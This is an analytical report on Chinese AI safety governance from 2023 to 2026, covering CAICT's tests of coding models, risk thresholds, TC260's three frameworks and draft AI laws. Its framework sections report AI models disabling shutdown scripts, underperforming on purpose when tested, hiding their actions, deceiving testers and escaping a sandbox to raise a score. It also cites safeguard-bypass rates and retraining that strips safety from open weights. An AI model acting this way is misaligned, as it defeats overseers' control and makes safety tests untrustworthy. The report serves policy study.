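The split between misuse and loss of control is perhaps more informative. A company can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests, as Chinese developers have had to do for political content since 2023. But filtering a model's answers will not stop it from deceiving its developers or resisting correction.

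### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT published a more specific warning about Chinese models. It tested 15 open-source coding models from three companies that had signed the December 2024 commitments. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released the ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November.

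| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The testers looked for ordinary failures, such as faulty code, and for misuse. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of their attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports. When testers used more advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT saw less danger in tasks where a model only explains code.

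These are high failure rates for models that anyone can download. A company can improve the safeguards on its own website, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, though, and later ones may refuse more reliably. They also don't show how much the models helped, because a beginner might have found similar code online and the results include no comparison with people working without AI.

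ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's results are anonymous, so a business choosing a model usually cannot tell which ones did badly. This may be because companies volunteer for the evaluations, partly through the AIIA, and might stop if CAICT embarrassed them. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in June and July 2026, again including coding models, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

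Some of CAICT's other tests show how broadly it understands *anquan*. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so sensitive material can appear there even when the final answer is acceptable. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. It also reported that the rate of harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to provoke it.

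### What companies disclose about themselves

DeepSeek published some of its own test results when its paper on R1 appeared in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. The company judged the safety of the model itself to be moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and better when combined with a separate system that screens for risk. It also warned that users might trick the model into dangerous answers or retrain a copy to remove its protections. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it gets only the moderately safe version and has to add the screening themselves.

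Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose more about their businesses when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* welcomed the listing documents as a new way to see how major Chinese developers talk about safety. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found in them that Z.ai tries to present itself as the only major Chinese developer to care deeply about safety as people understand it internationally. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, but others had joined by February 2025.

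Z.ai also told investors that large language models develop in five stages, the last two being self-perception and consciousness. It could not guarantee that it would reach them.

MiniMax wrote more about products. Its companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. The company looks forward to a time when everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them. ChinaTalk found that MiniMax acknowledged some legal risks if people misuse companions, but was otherwise optimistic about emotional attachment to AI. MiniMax also disclosed that it pays other companies to moderate content. Listing documents are useful for facts like this because securities law requires them, but their purpose is to warn shareholders about losses, so they mention dangers to the public mainly when those dangers might cost the company money.

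Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of everyday practice. An ethics committee reviews models before development and before launch. The company filters output with a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, and a "blue team" tests its defences. Z.ai gives mainstream media more weight in its training data, and its rules for labelling data follow the core socialist values. It also promises to comply strictly with the 2021 ethics code from the science ministry's committee.

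Z.ai also sets "red lines" that prohibit the use of its technology for lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance that infringes citizens' privacy and other unethical purposes. At Seoul, the company promised to define how dangerous a model may become before it stops developing it, but these rules only restrict customers.

Tencent also uses the phrase "safety red lines" in its principles for responsible AI, where it says it sets such lines and has a system for finding and handling risks during research, deployment and operation. It also promises to tell users what its AI can and cannot do. But the principles do not define the red lines or specify who decides that a product has crossed one. Tencent now describes more of a process for managing risk than it did in its ARCC principles of 2018, but outsiders still cannot check it.

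In August 2026 TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a new top-level department at ByteDance, equal in rank to Seed, Flow and the video app Douyin. Its head is Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. In October Concordia AI also covered a new safety department at ByteDance, probably the same one.

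The department's high rank could give safety staff more influence over products. But it reportedly grew out of a data team, and TechNode lists its work as finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating data for ByteDance's models. Good data can make a model safer, for example by leaving out instructions for making weapons. TechNode does not mention tests for dangerous abilities or the power to delay a launch, so it is too early to count the department as evidence of stricter control.

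### The objection that foreign indices overlook Chinese law

One response to the low grades is that Chinese companies make fewer promises because the state already tells them what to do. Researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba endorsed China's "misunderstood" regulatory framework in November 2025, according to the headline of an article that Concordia AI recommended. An American company may publish a policy on labelling AI images because it has a choice, but Chinese law requires the labels, so a Chinese company gains little by promising to add them.

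The objection is strongest for harms that Chinese rules cover, because a public chatbot needs the CAC's acceptance before launch. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover under some of the laws that apply to AI companies. In this respect, a Chinese developer faces a stronger outside check than a company that writes its own framework and can rewrite it when a competitor moves ahead.

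Another fair objection is that an index based on public documents will miss what companies tell the CAC in private. A few indicators also suit Western companies better. Under information sharing, reviewers consider whether a company reports to a G7 process, has signed an EU code of practice and has answered the institute's own questionnaire. But these indicators cannot explain the low overall grades, because information sharing is one of the better areas for all three Chinese companies and leaving it out would lower their averages.

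The institute's ratings already include credit for Chinese law. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, and one of the reviewers was Zeng Yi, who is also among CnAISDA's leaders. It writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety.

The objection is weakest on extreme risks. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly deals with frontier risks or explains how to assess them. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, so they do not clearly require anyone to stop developing a dangerous model.

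The tests the CAC requires have a similar gap because they emphasise content. A company can pass all of them and still know little about whether its model would help someone attack a power station. CAICT wrote in its November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

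The index is also slightly out of date, because its evidence ends in early June 2026. Since then, Z.ai has released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and ByteDance has set up its department. These steps might improve a grade or two, but a published framework with thresholds would improve them more. Chinese law does not prevent a company from writing one.

In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red teaming. For now, it depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time. Officials may well learn of a dangerous ability in a Chinese model before the public does, but only if the developer has looked for it and decides to tell them.

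## 2024 to 2026: Risk frameworks from research institutes and from the state

The companies' safety commitments of December 2024 did not define a level of danger at which a developer has to stop. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI tried to define one in July 2025 by publishing a set of thresholds for frontier models. In November, CAICT published a method for ranking AI risks, in which it gave loss of control a medium-low priority. Meanwhile, TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, issued three versions of its Safety Governance Framework, each more concrete than the last about AI that escapes human control.

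All of these texts are voluntary. They differ on how to treat potential disasters that have not yet happened, and on who should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### How the Shanghai thresholds work

Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab set out the basic idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They want safety to improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a chart of the two. A "red line" marks an extreme danger that nobody should accept, and a "yellow line" marks the point at which a model is getting close to it. Models below the yellow line need only basic tests, but developers have to add stricter checks and safeguards once a model crosses it. The researchers present the yellow line as an extension of policies such as the Responsible Scaling Policy of the US company Anthropic.

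The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 turned this into a procedure. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the lab and Concordia AI meant it as an example for other developers to adopt. They issued version 2.0 in July 2026. A companion paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), describes the framework's six stages: identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse the model, evaluate the result, reduce the risk and supervise the whole process. The framework groups risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic effects on society. It sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

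One red line for biology is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Developers test for this with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at practical research tasks.

Developers cannot judge how dangerous a model is from its score on such a test alone, because the same ability is more dangerous in some circumstances than in others. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it and what it can do without its safeguards. They then want developers to compare the danger with society's ability to withstand it, for example through better cybersecurity or checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A model crosses a threshold when the danger exceeds what society can withstand.

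The result puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | What the developer does | What changes for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploys the model with standard measures | Publishes the weights in full and watches for effects |
| Yellow | Adds safeguards and obtains authorisation | Releases in stages, to vetted users only, or through an online service |
| Red | Restricts development and deployment | Suspends the release until a new evaluation |

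This is sensible in principle but hard to check from outside. Tse and colleagues call the threshold decision a "holistic judgment", so two developers could assign the same scores to different zones. Each developer's own committees make the decision, and a company under pressure to launch has a reason to prefer the green zone.

### What the lab found when it tested models

Shanghai AI Lab immediately applied the thresholds in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testing leading models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

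No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The clearest warning was about persuasion, where most models influenced people well enough to reach the yellow zone. Under the lab's procedure, this should have led to stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, but the procedure is voluntary and the models came from many developers.

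The findings are also old for this field. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated them in February. It focuses on five of the dangers, makes the cyberattack scenarios harder and adds tests of agents, including tests of how an agent's behaviour can go wrong as it builds up its own memory and tools.

Tests like these can understate a danger. A tester who fails to get a dangerous answer may have asked in the wrong way. Tse and colleagues also note that frontier models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes a green result less reassuring for the most capable models than for simple ones.

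### Z.ai and the problem of open weights

Three people from Z.ai worked with Concordia AI on the open-weight companion text, which appeared in November 2026. It is the closest a Chinese company in this debate has come to publicly endorsing thresholds. But the text offers advice to developers in general, and Z.ai does not commit in it to withholding any of its own models. It would therefore only partly address the Future of Life Institute's complaint that Z.ai had no safety framework.

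Open weights cause the most trouble in the yellow zone. Under version 2.0, a developer that sees a warning can check who its users are, filter their inputs and outputs, and monitor where people run the model. All of these measures require the developer to control access, so it can't use any of them once someone has downloaded the weights.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. They also want developers to test the worst case before release by attacking their own model, for instance by retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests. After release, a professional team could do the same and share the altered copy with people who have no technical skill.

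Safety training is easy to undo. Some of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material before the model learns it seems to last longer, because the model then has no such knowledge to reactivate. But a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

Two of the recommendations suit a company that publishes its weights. One is that models well below the level of the best closed models need only simplified tests and self-governance, on the grounds that they add little to what criminals can already get. But if the best closed models are dangerous, a model slightly behind them may be dangerous too, and it lacks their controls. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up.

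The other is the decision not to count loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows it does. This is debatable, because a developer can repair or switch off a misbehaving model on its own servers but not a copy on somebody else's.

### CAICT's ranking, and one risk under both methods

CAICT wrote instead for companies with many problems and limited staff. In December 2024, its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) (AI risk governance report) proposed a practical routine of governance, risk identification, assessment and response. The November 2025 method helps companies decide which risks to address first by ranking each one by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It gives loss of control medium-low priority.

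The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025) (research report on AI safety governance) helps explain this practical attitude. CAICT compares the spread of AI through the economy to a flywheel and argues that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside it. If safety is a condition for growth, the faults that businesses meet every day come first. CAICT's own tests of coding models also focused on such faults and on misuse.

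A coding agent that sometimes hides its actions from its testers is showing a form of strategic deception, which could lead to loss of control if the agent became capable enough.

Under the Shanghai procedure, the company would test how often and how skilfully the agent deceives people. If the results crossed the yellow line, it would have to strengthen its safeguards and restrict the release, even if nobody had yet been harmed. If they crossed the red line, it would suspend the release. The company's other problems would not affect either decision.

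Under CAICT's method, the company would compare deception with the other risks on its list. Loss of control could cause extremely severe harm, so its medium-low ranking must come from the other two criteria. CAICT presumably thinks the danger is unlikely for now, or the technology is too immature. The company would therefore probably address insecure code and leaked personal data first.

There is a good case for CAICT's approach, because insecure code harms customers now and a small company focused on machine takeover might neglect it. A ranking can also change every year. The main weakness is that the approach relies on estimates of likelihood. Companies can count past data leaks, but they have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of a first one, so a low estimate may only mean that nobody knows. The thresholds avoid this problem because they depend on what a model can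 do, which testers can at least try to measure.

A company could use both methods, with CAICT's ranking for everyday faults and a fixed threshold for the few dangers that could cause irreversible harm. If it uses only the ranking, a severe danger can stay in the middle of the list until the first accident.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Safety Governance Framework

TC260 issued its first Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced the year before. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) made the framework available to European readers. TC260 divided AI risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased data and opaque algorithms, and those that arise when people use it.

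TC260 had already warned that AI could help people without expert knowledge make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the section on ethics, it described a future in which AI obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans. TC260 also proposed registering systems whose computing power and reasoning ability reached "a certain threshold", but gave no number.

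Version 1.0 was mostly positive about open models. TC260 encouraged developers to share AI technology as open source, partly to make supply chains safer, but it warned that a flaw in one foundation model could pass to every product built on that model.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, after DeepSeek's success had made Chinese open-weight models famous. TC260 now warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The new version added a third class of risks, called "derivative", which includes loss of control and effects on jobs and ethics. It also set out principles for trustworthy AI and a method for grading risks on five levels, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

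The treatment of loss of control changed most. The 2024 framework listed it near the end of the risks, and a year later preventing it was one of the guiding principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, explained the change in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang called the change a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported.

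A week after version 2.0, TC260 published a guide to emergencies caused by AI, with categories and grades for incidents. AI Safety in China pointed out that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. This was a missed opportunity, because a company would turn to an emergency plan for instructions if it lost control of a model.

### Version 3.0: deceptive models and agents

When TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, the committee could cite reported cases of some of these dangers. A model may break rules to finish a task, obtain access and resources without permission, deceive its testers, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's instructions.

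A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after an instruction to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested, did worse on purpose and concealed their actions. One model escaped its isolated environment and broke into real systems outside to get a better test score. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable.

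That last warning is awkward for the CAC because it relies on tests before launch to approve chatbots, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass them. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, proposed a partial remedy in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) (what Framework 3.0 focuses on). Li said testing should continue as the technology changes and should combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and inspections by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, admitted in the same article that China still lacks regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

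In its preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress, as models learn and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If models help build their successors, the time between a yellow line and a red one could shrink, and testers may have less than a year to respond.

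The last of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI "always under human control". To achieve this, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. It also mentions loss of control over agents as a prominent risk, and wants experts to study common international guidelines for catastrophic risks.

Yet TC260 still calls innovation and development the "first priority". In the same sentence, it gives development and safety equal weight and describes preventing risks as the starting point and the goal. A reader could use the sentence to defend almost any decision. In practice it probably means that officials should look for a way to allow a product with safeguards before they consider stopping it. The first principle supports this reading, because it calls for tolerance and for regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies may try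 new products under supervision and make mistakes. It also requires timely measures against threats to human survival, but does not specify what they are.

TC260 treats open-weight models more even-handedly than in either earlier version. It warns that anyone can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy, but it adds that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards and users cannot adjust them. The committee also asks developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, explain the risks to users and name prohibited uses.

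### What TC260 proposes for agents

Version 3.0 is the first to give agents and robots their own headings. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) (AI safety governance, upgraded again). Wen said that earlier internet rules dealt with real life as it appeared online, whereas what an agent does online can affect the physical world.

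TC260 groups the risks of agents under four headings. An agent may have too much access, or an attacker may steal its identity. It may misunderstand a task or drift from it. Someone may tamper with the tools it uses. Its memory, which carries information from one task to the next, may become distorted, or an attacker may corrupt it or steal data from it. Robots add the risk of injury, and a fault in one robot can spread to all the others in its group.

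In the Chinese text, an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages, compared with three on grading risks and two on trustworthy AI. TC260 published a separate report on agents in 2026, which lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards.

The standards are likely to matter more than the list. A framework can state that an agent should not exceed its permissions, but a standard can define how to test for this and what counts as a pass. The CAC could then use that test when deciding which products may launch, as it did with chatbots. Industry is also writing its own rules. In November 2026, CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 16 other organisations launched a self-discipline pact for agents (People's Daily Online, 2026).

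### Who drafted the state framework

TC260 collected opinions from across the Chinese AI community for version 1.0 of its framework, and Geopolitechs describes the result as a consensus that industry could broadly accept. The national computer emergency response centre led the work on version 2.0, with research institutes and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

The official announcement of the latest version, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) (Framework 3.0 released), names only two organisations besides TC260 and the CAC: the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support centre, both part of the CAC. It refers to the other drafters as professional bodies, research institutes and companies.

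Companies took part in all three rounds. Nobody can tell from their names which warnings they supported or opposed, but large developers knew about these dangers, since their staff had worked on the text.

State media sometimes give the framework more authority than it has. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) both credit it to the Chinese government, but it formally comes from a standards committee and is not legally binding. Wen described it to CCTV as a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, which is a fair account of its practical force, since a company that ignored it might have more difficulty in its next dealings with the CAC.

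### The documents compared

| Document | Risks named | Thresholds | Who decides | Duty to stop | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025 and 2026 | Misuse, accidents, loss of control, systemic risks | Yellow and red lines | The developer | Recommended at a red line | None |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai, November 2026 | Misuse and accidents made worse by open weights | The same lines, applied more strictly | The developer, with hosting platforms | Suspend release at a red line | None |
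| CAICT's ranking, November 2025 | A wide range, with loss of control at medium-low priority | Priorities instead of thresholds | The company | None | None |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Technical faults, misuse, weapons, future loss of control | Registration above an unspecified level | Companies, with state guidance | None | None |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Adds abuse of open models and wider social effects | Five grades of risk | Companies, with state guidance | None | None |
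| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Adds deceptive models, self-improvement, agents and robots | Grades by use, intelligence and scale | Companies, with outside checks and state inspections | None | None, but a yardstick for regulators |
| TC260's agent report, 2026 | 11 threats from agents | Left to eight proposed standards | Standards writers | None | None |

Only the texts Concordia AI produced with Shanghai AI Lab and with Z.ai link a test result to a decision to stop. None of them assigns that decision to the state, although Chinese scholars have separately proposed a legal power to halt dangerous AI.

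### Which institute ideas reached the state texts

The evidence that Shanghai AI Lab influenced the state's framework is strongest for the general aim of human control. The lab had built its safety programme around extreme risks before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025, and the CAC then published a commentary by one of the lab's researchers. The commentary shows that officials trusted the lab to explain the change, but not that the lab wrote it. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework had also mentioned loss of control before the lab published its yellow and red lines.

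The warning about self-improving AI also has several possible sources. The lab tested for uncontrolled AI research in July 2025. In the same month, according to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the Shanghai conference that self-improvement could lead to loss of control. Both came over a year before version 3.0. But developers abroad were discussing the same risk, and the framework's examples of deceptive models come from industry reports, so TC260 could have based its warning on news coverage instead.

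CAICT used the phrase "trustworthy AI" in the title of a 2021 white paper, four years before the trustworthy AI principles appeared in version 2.0. The phrase was common internationally by then, so the shared wording is weak evidence that version 2.0 drew on the white paper.

The lab looks for specific dangerous abilities, which makes its framework demanding. TC260 has been slower to adopt this approach and grades a system by its use, intelligence and scale. Those criteria suit a regulator that has to cover everything from hospital software to chatbots, but they work less well for an unreleased model, which has no users but may already be able to attack a network. The principles of version 3.0 also have no equivalent of the lab's red zone, in which a model must be suspended.

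CAICT's view has not prevailed either. Ten months after CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority, TC260 called loss of control over agents a prominent risk. The two bodies answer to different regulators, CAICT to MIIT and TC260 to the CAC. But agents had also become much more capable in the meantime, and CAICT might rank the danger higher today.

### Does "safety" mean control of information?

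Critics such as China Media Project argue that foreign readers should be wary of these frameworks because official AI safety includes protecting the party's control of information. Version 3.0 gives them some support. In it, TC260 describes attacks that get a model to produce "illegal information", and uses the same phrase when listing the consequences of bad training data. In China, illegal information can include both instructions for a crime and calls for political change.

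The framework also counts export controls as a safety risk. Under supply-chain risks, TC260 lists controls by "individual countries" that could cut China off from chips and software, though American officials would describe the same controls as a safety measure.

The criticism has practical consequences. Foreign governments that cooperate with Chinese institutes on testing have to make sure they are not helping to improve censorship. Companies also have a limited number of safety engineers, and those who spend the month updating a bank of political questions can't use that time to check whether the model can resist being shut down.

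Others reply that the provisions on severe risks are real and growing. The three frameworks support them, since TC260 gave a brief warning about the future in 2024 and described reported cases of deception in 2026. Severe risks also appear at a higher level, in a white paper that the central government published in late 2025. It discusses the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI thought it was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight this risk, although its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks driven by AI.

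MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements in favour of controlling AI risks. MIRI is an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for such signals. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers were warning about.

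The leadership's commitment to these views is harder to judge. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not settled its position on it. That would explain why TC260 can write so freely about machines that deceive their testers while keeping development as the first priority in the same text.

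Both sides have evidence, since the political content is mostly in the tests that a chatbot must pass and the severe risks are mostly in the frameworks. Wang Yingchun's commentary lists national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival together as things the framework should protect, which shows that officials need not see any conflict between these concerns. The critics would have a weaker case if TC260 turned its warnings into a standard with a pass mark, such as one for how reliably an agent stops when told to.

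## 2023 to 2026: The argument over a national AI law, and the rules on AI companions

TC260's frameworks cannot make a company stop developing a dangerous model, and the Interim Measures of 2023 mostly do not cover unreleased models. A national AI law could fill both gaps. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. Four groups of legal scholars have since published drafts, but the government has not. Experts disagree about whether China needs a general law yet.

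Meanwhile, the CAC kept regulating one product at a time. In December 2025 it published draft rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as a user's friend, relative or lover. The final rules of April 2026 were looser on companies than the draft in some respects and stricter in others, so they are a useful recent test of industry's influence.

### What officials have promised

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), Graham Webster writes that the State Council "quietly announced" its plan for a national AI law a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The law then became less urgent. Concordia AI found the legislature's later plans vaguer, and concluded in late 2025 that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not a priority.

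Officials became more forthcoming in 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| March | He Rong, minister of justice | Speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields |
| 31 July | Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the NDRC, the economic planning agency | Speed up the legislative process for the AI law |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology | Speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation |

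The March and November statements appear in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) (China will speed up foundational, comprehensive AI legislation), and the July one on the business news site TMTPost (2026). Moving from "research" to a "legislative process" is some progress, but none of the three speakers gave a date. Wang spoke at a briefing on the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, so a law could still be years away. The translator David Cowhig (2026) expects the legislature to discuss a draft in 2027 but cites no official source.

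Beijing Daily (2026) published a fuller account of Wang's remarks, in which Wang described two kinds of legislation. A general law would provide the main structure of the system. More specific laws would cover what all AI depends on (data, computing power and algorithms) and AI's most important uses. The phrase "foundational, comprehensive" could describe a general law that is a short statement of principles or one that is a long code, and Chinese scholars have drafted both.

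Wang also promised much that companies would welcome, including transition periods for new policies, cheaper compliance, and regulatory sandboxes in different fields. The NDRC also wants regulators to recognise each other's findings, which should spare companies from proving the same thing twice. Officials would review the rules periodically and change those that no longer fit. In return, developers and operators would promptly disclose safety risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, though Wang did not say whether this would be mandatory.

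It is probably significant that these promises came from the NDRC, which is responsible for economic growth and signed the 2023 chatbot rules directly after the CAC. An AI law that the NDRC helps shape is likely to promote the industry as well as restrain it.

### Legislating in pieces

The legislature has already added AI to one major statute, the Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee amended the law in October 2025, and the new Article 20 took effect on 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, developing training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. The article places no duties on developers, but agencies can now cite a national law when they write more specific AI rules.

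Other statutes may follow the same pattern. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the Standing Committee in August, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. In 2017, Tencent and CAICT had worried about late road tests for such vehicles. A chapter in a traffic law can cover drivers, roads and accidents in detail without legislators first having to agree on a definition of AI.

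The Standing Committee's next session ended on 6 November, three days after Wang's briefing. The committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China joined an international body for AI before it had a general AI law.

Cities and provinces are legislating too. In October, the state magazine *Liaowang* (2026) described local AI laws as a way to try out approaches for later national rules on AI safety. China has often tested economic policies locally before applying them nationally, and Tencent asked for pilots of this kind in 2020. Local trials work better for delivery robots than for frontier models, because a model released in Hangzhou is available everywhere the same day.

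### The scholars' drafts

Scholars' drafts vary greatly in how much they influence legislation. DigiChina gives the example of China's law on personal information. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) finished a draft in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the project then stalled. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. A draft AI law could go out of date much faster.

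| Draft | Form | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| CASS, August 2023 | Comprehensive law | Government permits for AI on a "negative list" |
| China University of Political Science and Law, 2024 | Comprehensive law | Extra duties for "critical" AI |
| Nanjing University, April 2026 | Basic law of 13 pages | Banned uses, high-risk activities and limits on the state |
| Zhejiang University, October and November 2026 | Expert proposal with detailed rules | Limits on what an agent may do for its user |

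The CASS draft would require a permit to develop or release anything on its negative list, so the state could intervene while a model was still in the laboratory. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum, points out that the drafters did not explain how officials would compile the list. Most companies would hardly notice the law if the list contained only a few extremely capable models, but they could spend months waiting for permits if it covered ordinary chatbots.

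The same draft sets additional requirements for foundation models. An independent body, made up mostly of external members, would have to publish an annual social responsibility report on each model. Two articles require human control of AI, including when it operates autonomously. These provisions date from August 2023, two years before TC260 made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

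Scholars at Nanjing University drafted a shorter, basic law. It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the two earlier drafts, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The lead author, Chen Kun, wants three separate laws alongside it, on risk, innovation and the use of AI by public bodies. The legislature could pass the basic law without settling every detail of the other three.

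The Nanjing draft divides risky AI into two tiers. It would ban uses that harm national security, support terrorism, seriously violate human dignity or manipulate minors. It would also ban unlawful discrimination and unlawful surveillance on a large scale. The word "unlawful" leaves room for any surveillance that Chinese law permits. But four articles would restrict the state's own use of AI, and affected people would gain rights.

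The high-risk tier is broad. It includes AI that affects life, safety, major property or fundamental rights, and AI in courts, schools, hospitals, banks and hiring. It also includes systems capable of deep synthesis, automated decisions or large-scale dissemination if they might cause a systemic risk. Most popular chatbots can do at least one of these things, so regulators would have to decide which risks count as systemic. Like TC260's grades, the tiers mainly reflect how people use AI and whom it affects, so they would be harder to apply to a model that has no users yet but can already deceive its testers.

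Zhejiang University's scholars paid more attention to everyday disputes and complaints from business. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) (Zhejiang University's proposed AI law appears), the first version of their proposed law addresses three such complaints: repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on smaller firms. It also covers training on illustrators' work without permission, responsibility for a chatbot's errors, and evidence in face-swapping cases.

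The second version, released on 7 November, adds rules for agents. In a Cover News report that Cowhig translated, Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, says, for example, that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants may not order or pay for a meal. The user must be able to specify the task's purpose, how much authority the agent has, how long that authority lasts and whether the agent may delegate it. An agent that needs more authority must ask again, and may not obtain it by reinterpreting the task or calling another tool.

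Two months earlier, TC260 had warned about agents with too much access. The Zhejiang draft would turn that warning into a rule that a court could apply. If a user asked an agent only to compare dinner options and it placed an order, the user could show that the order went beyond the instruction. Vague instructions, such as "sort out dinner", are likely to be harder to judge, because the user has given the agent some authority but its extent is unclear.

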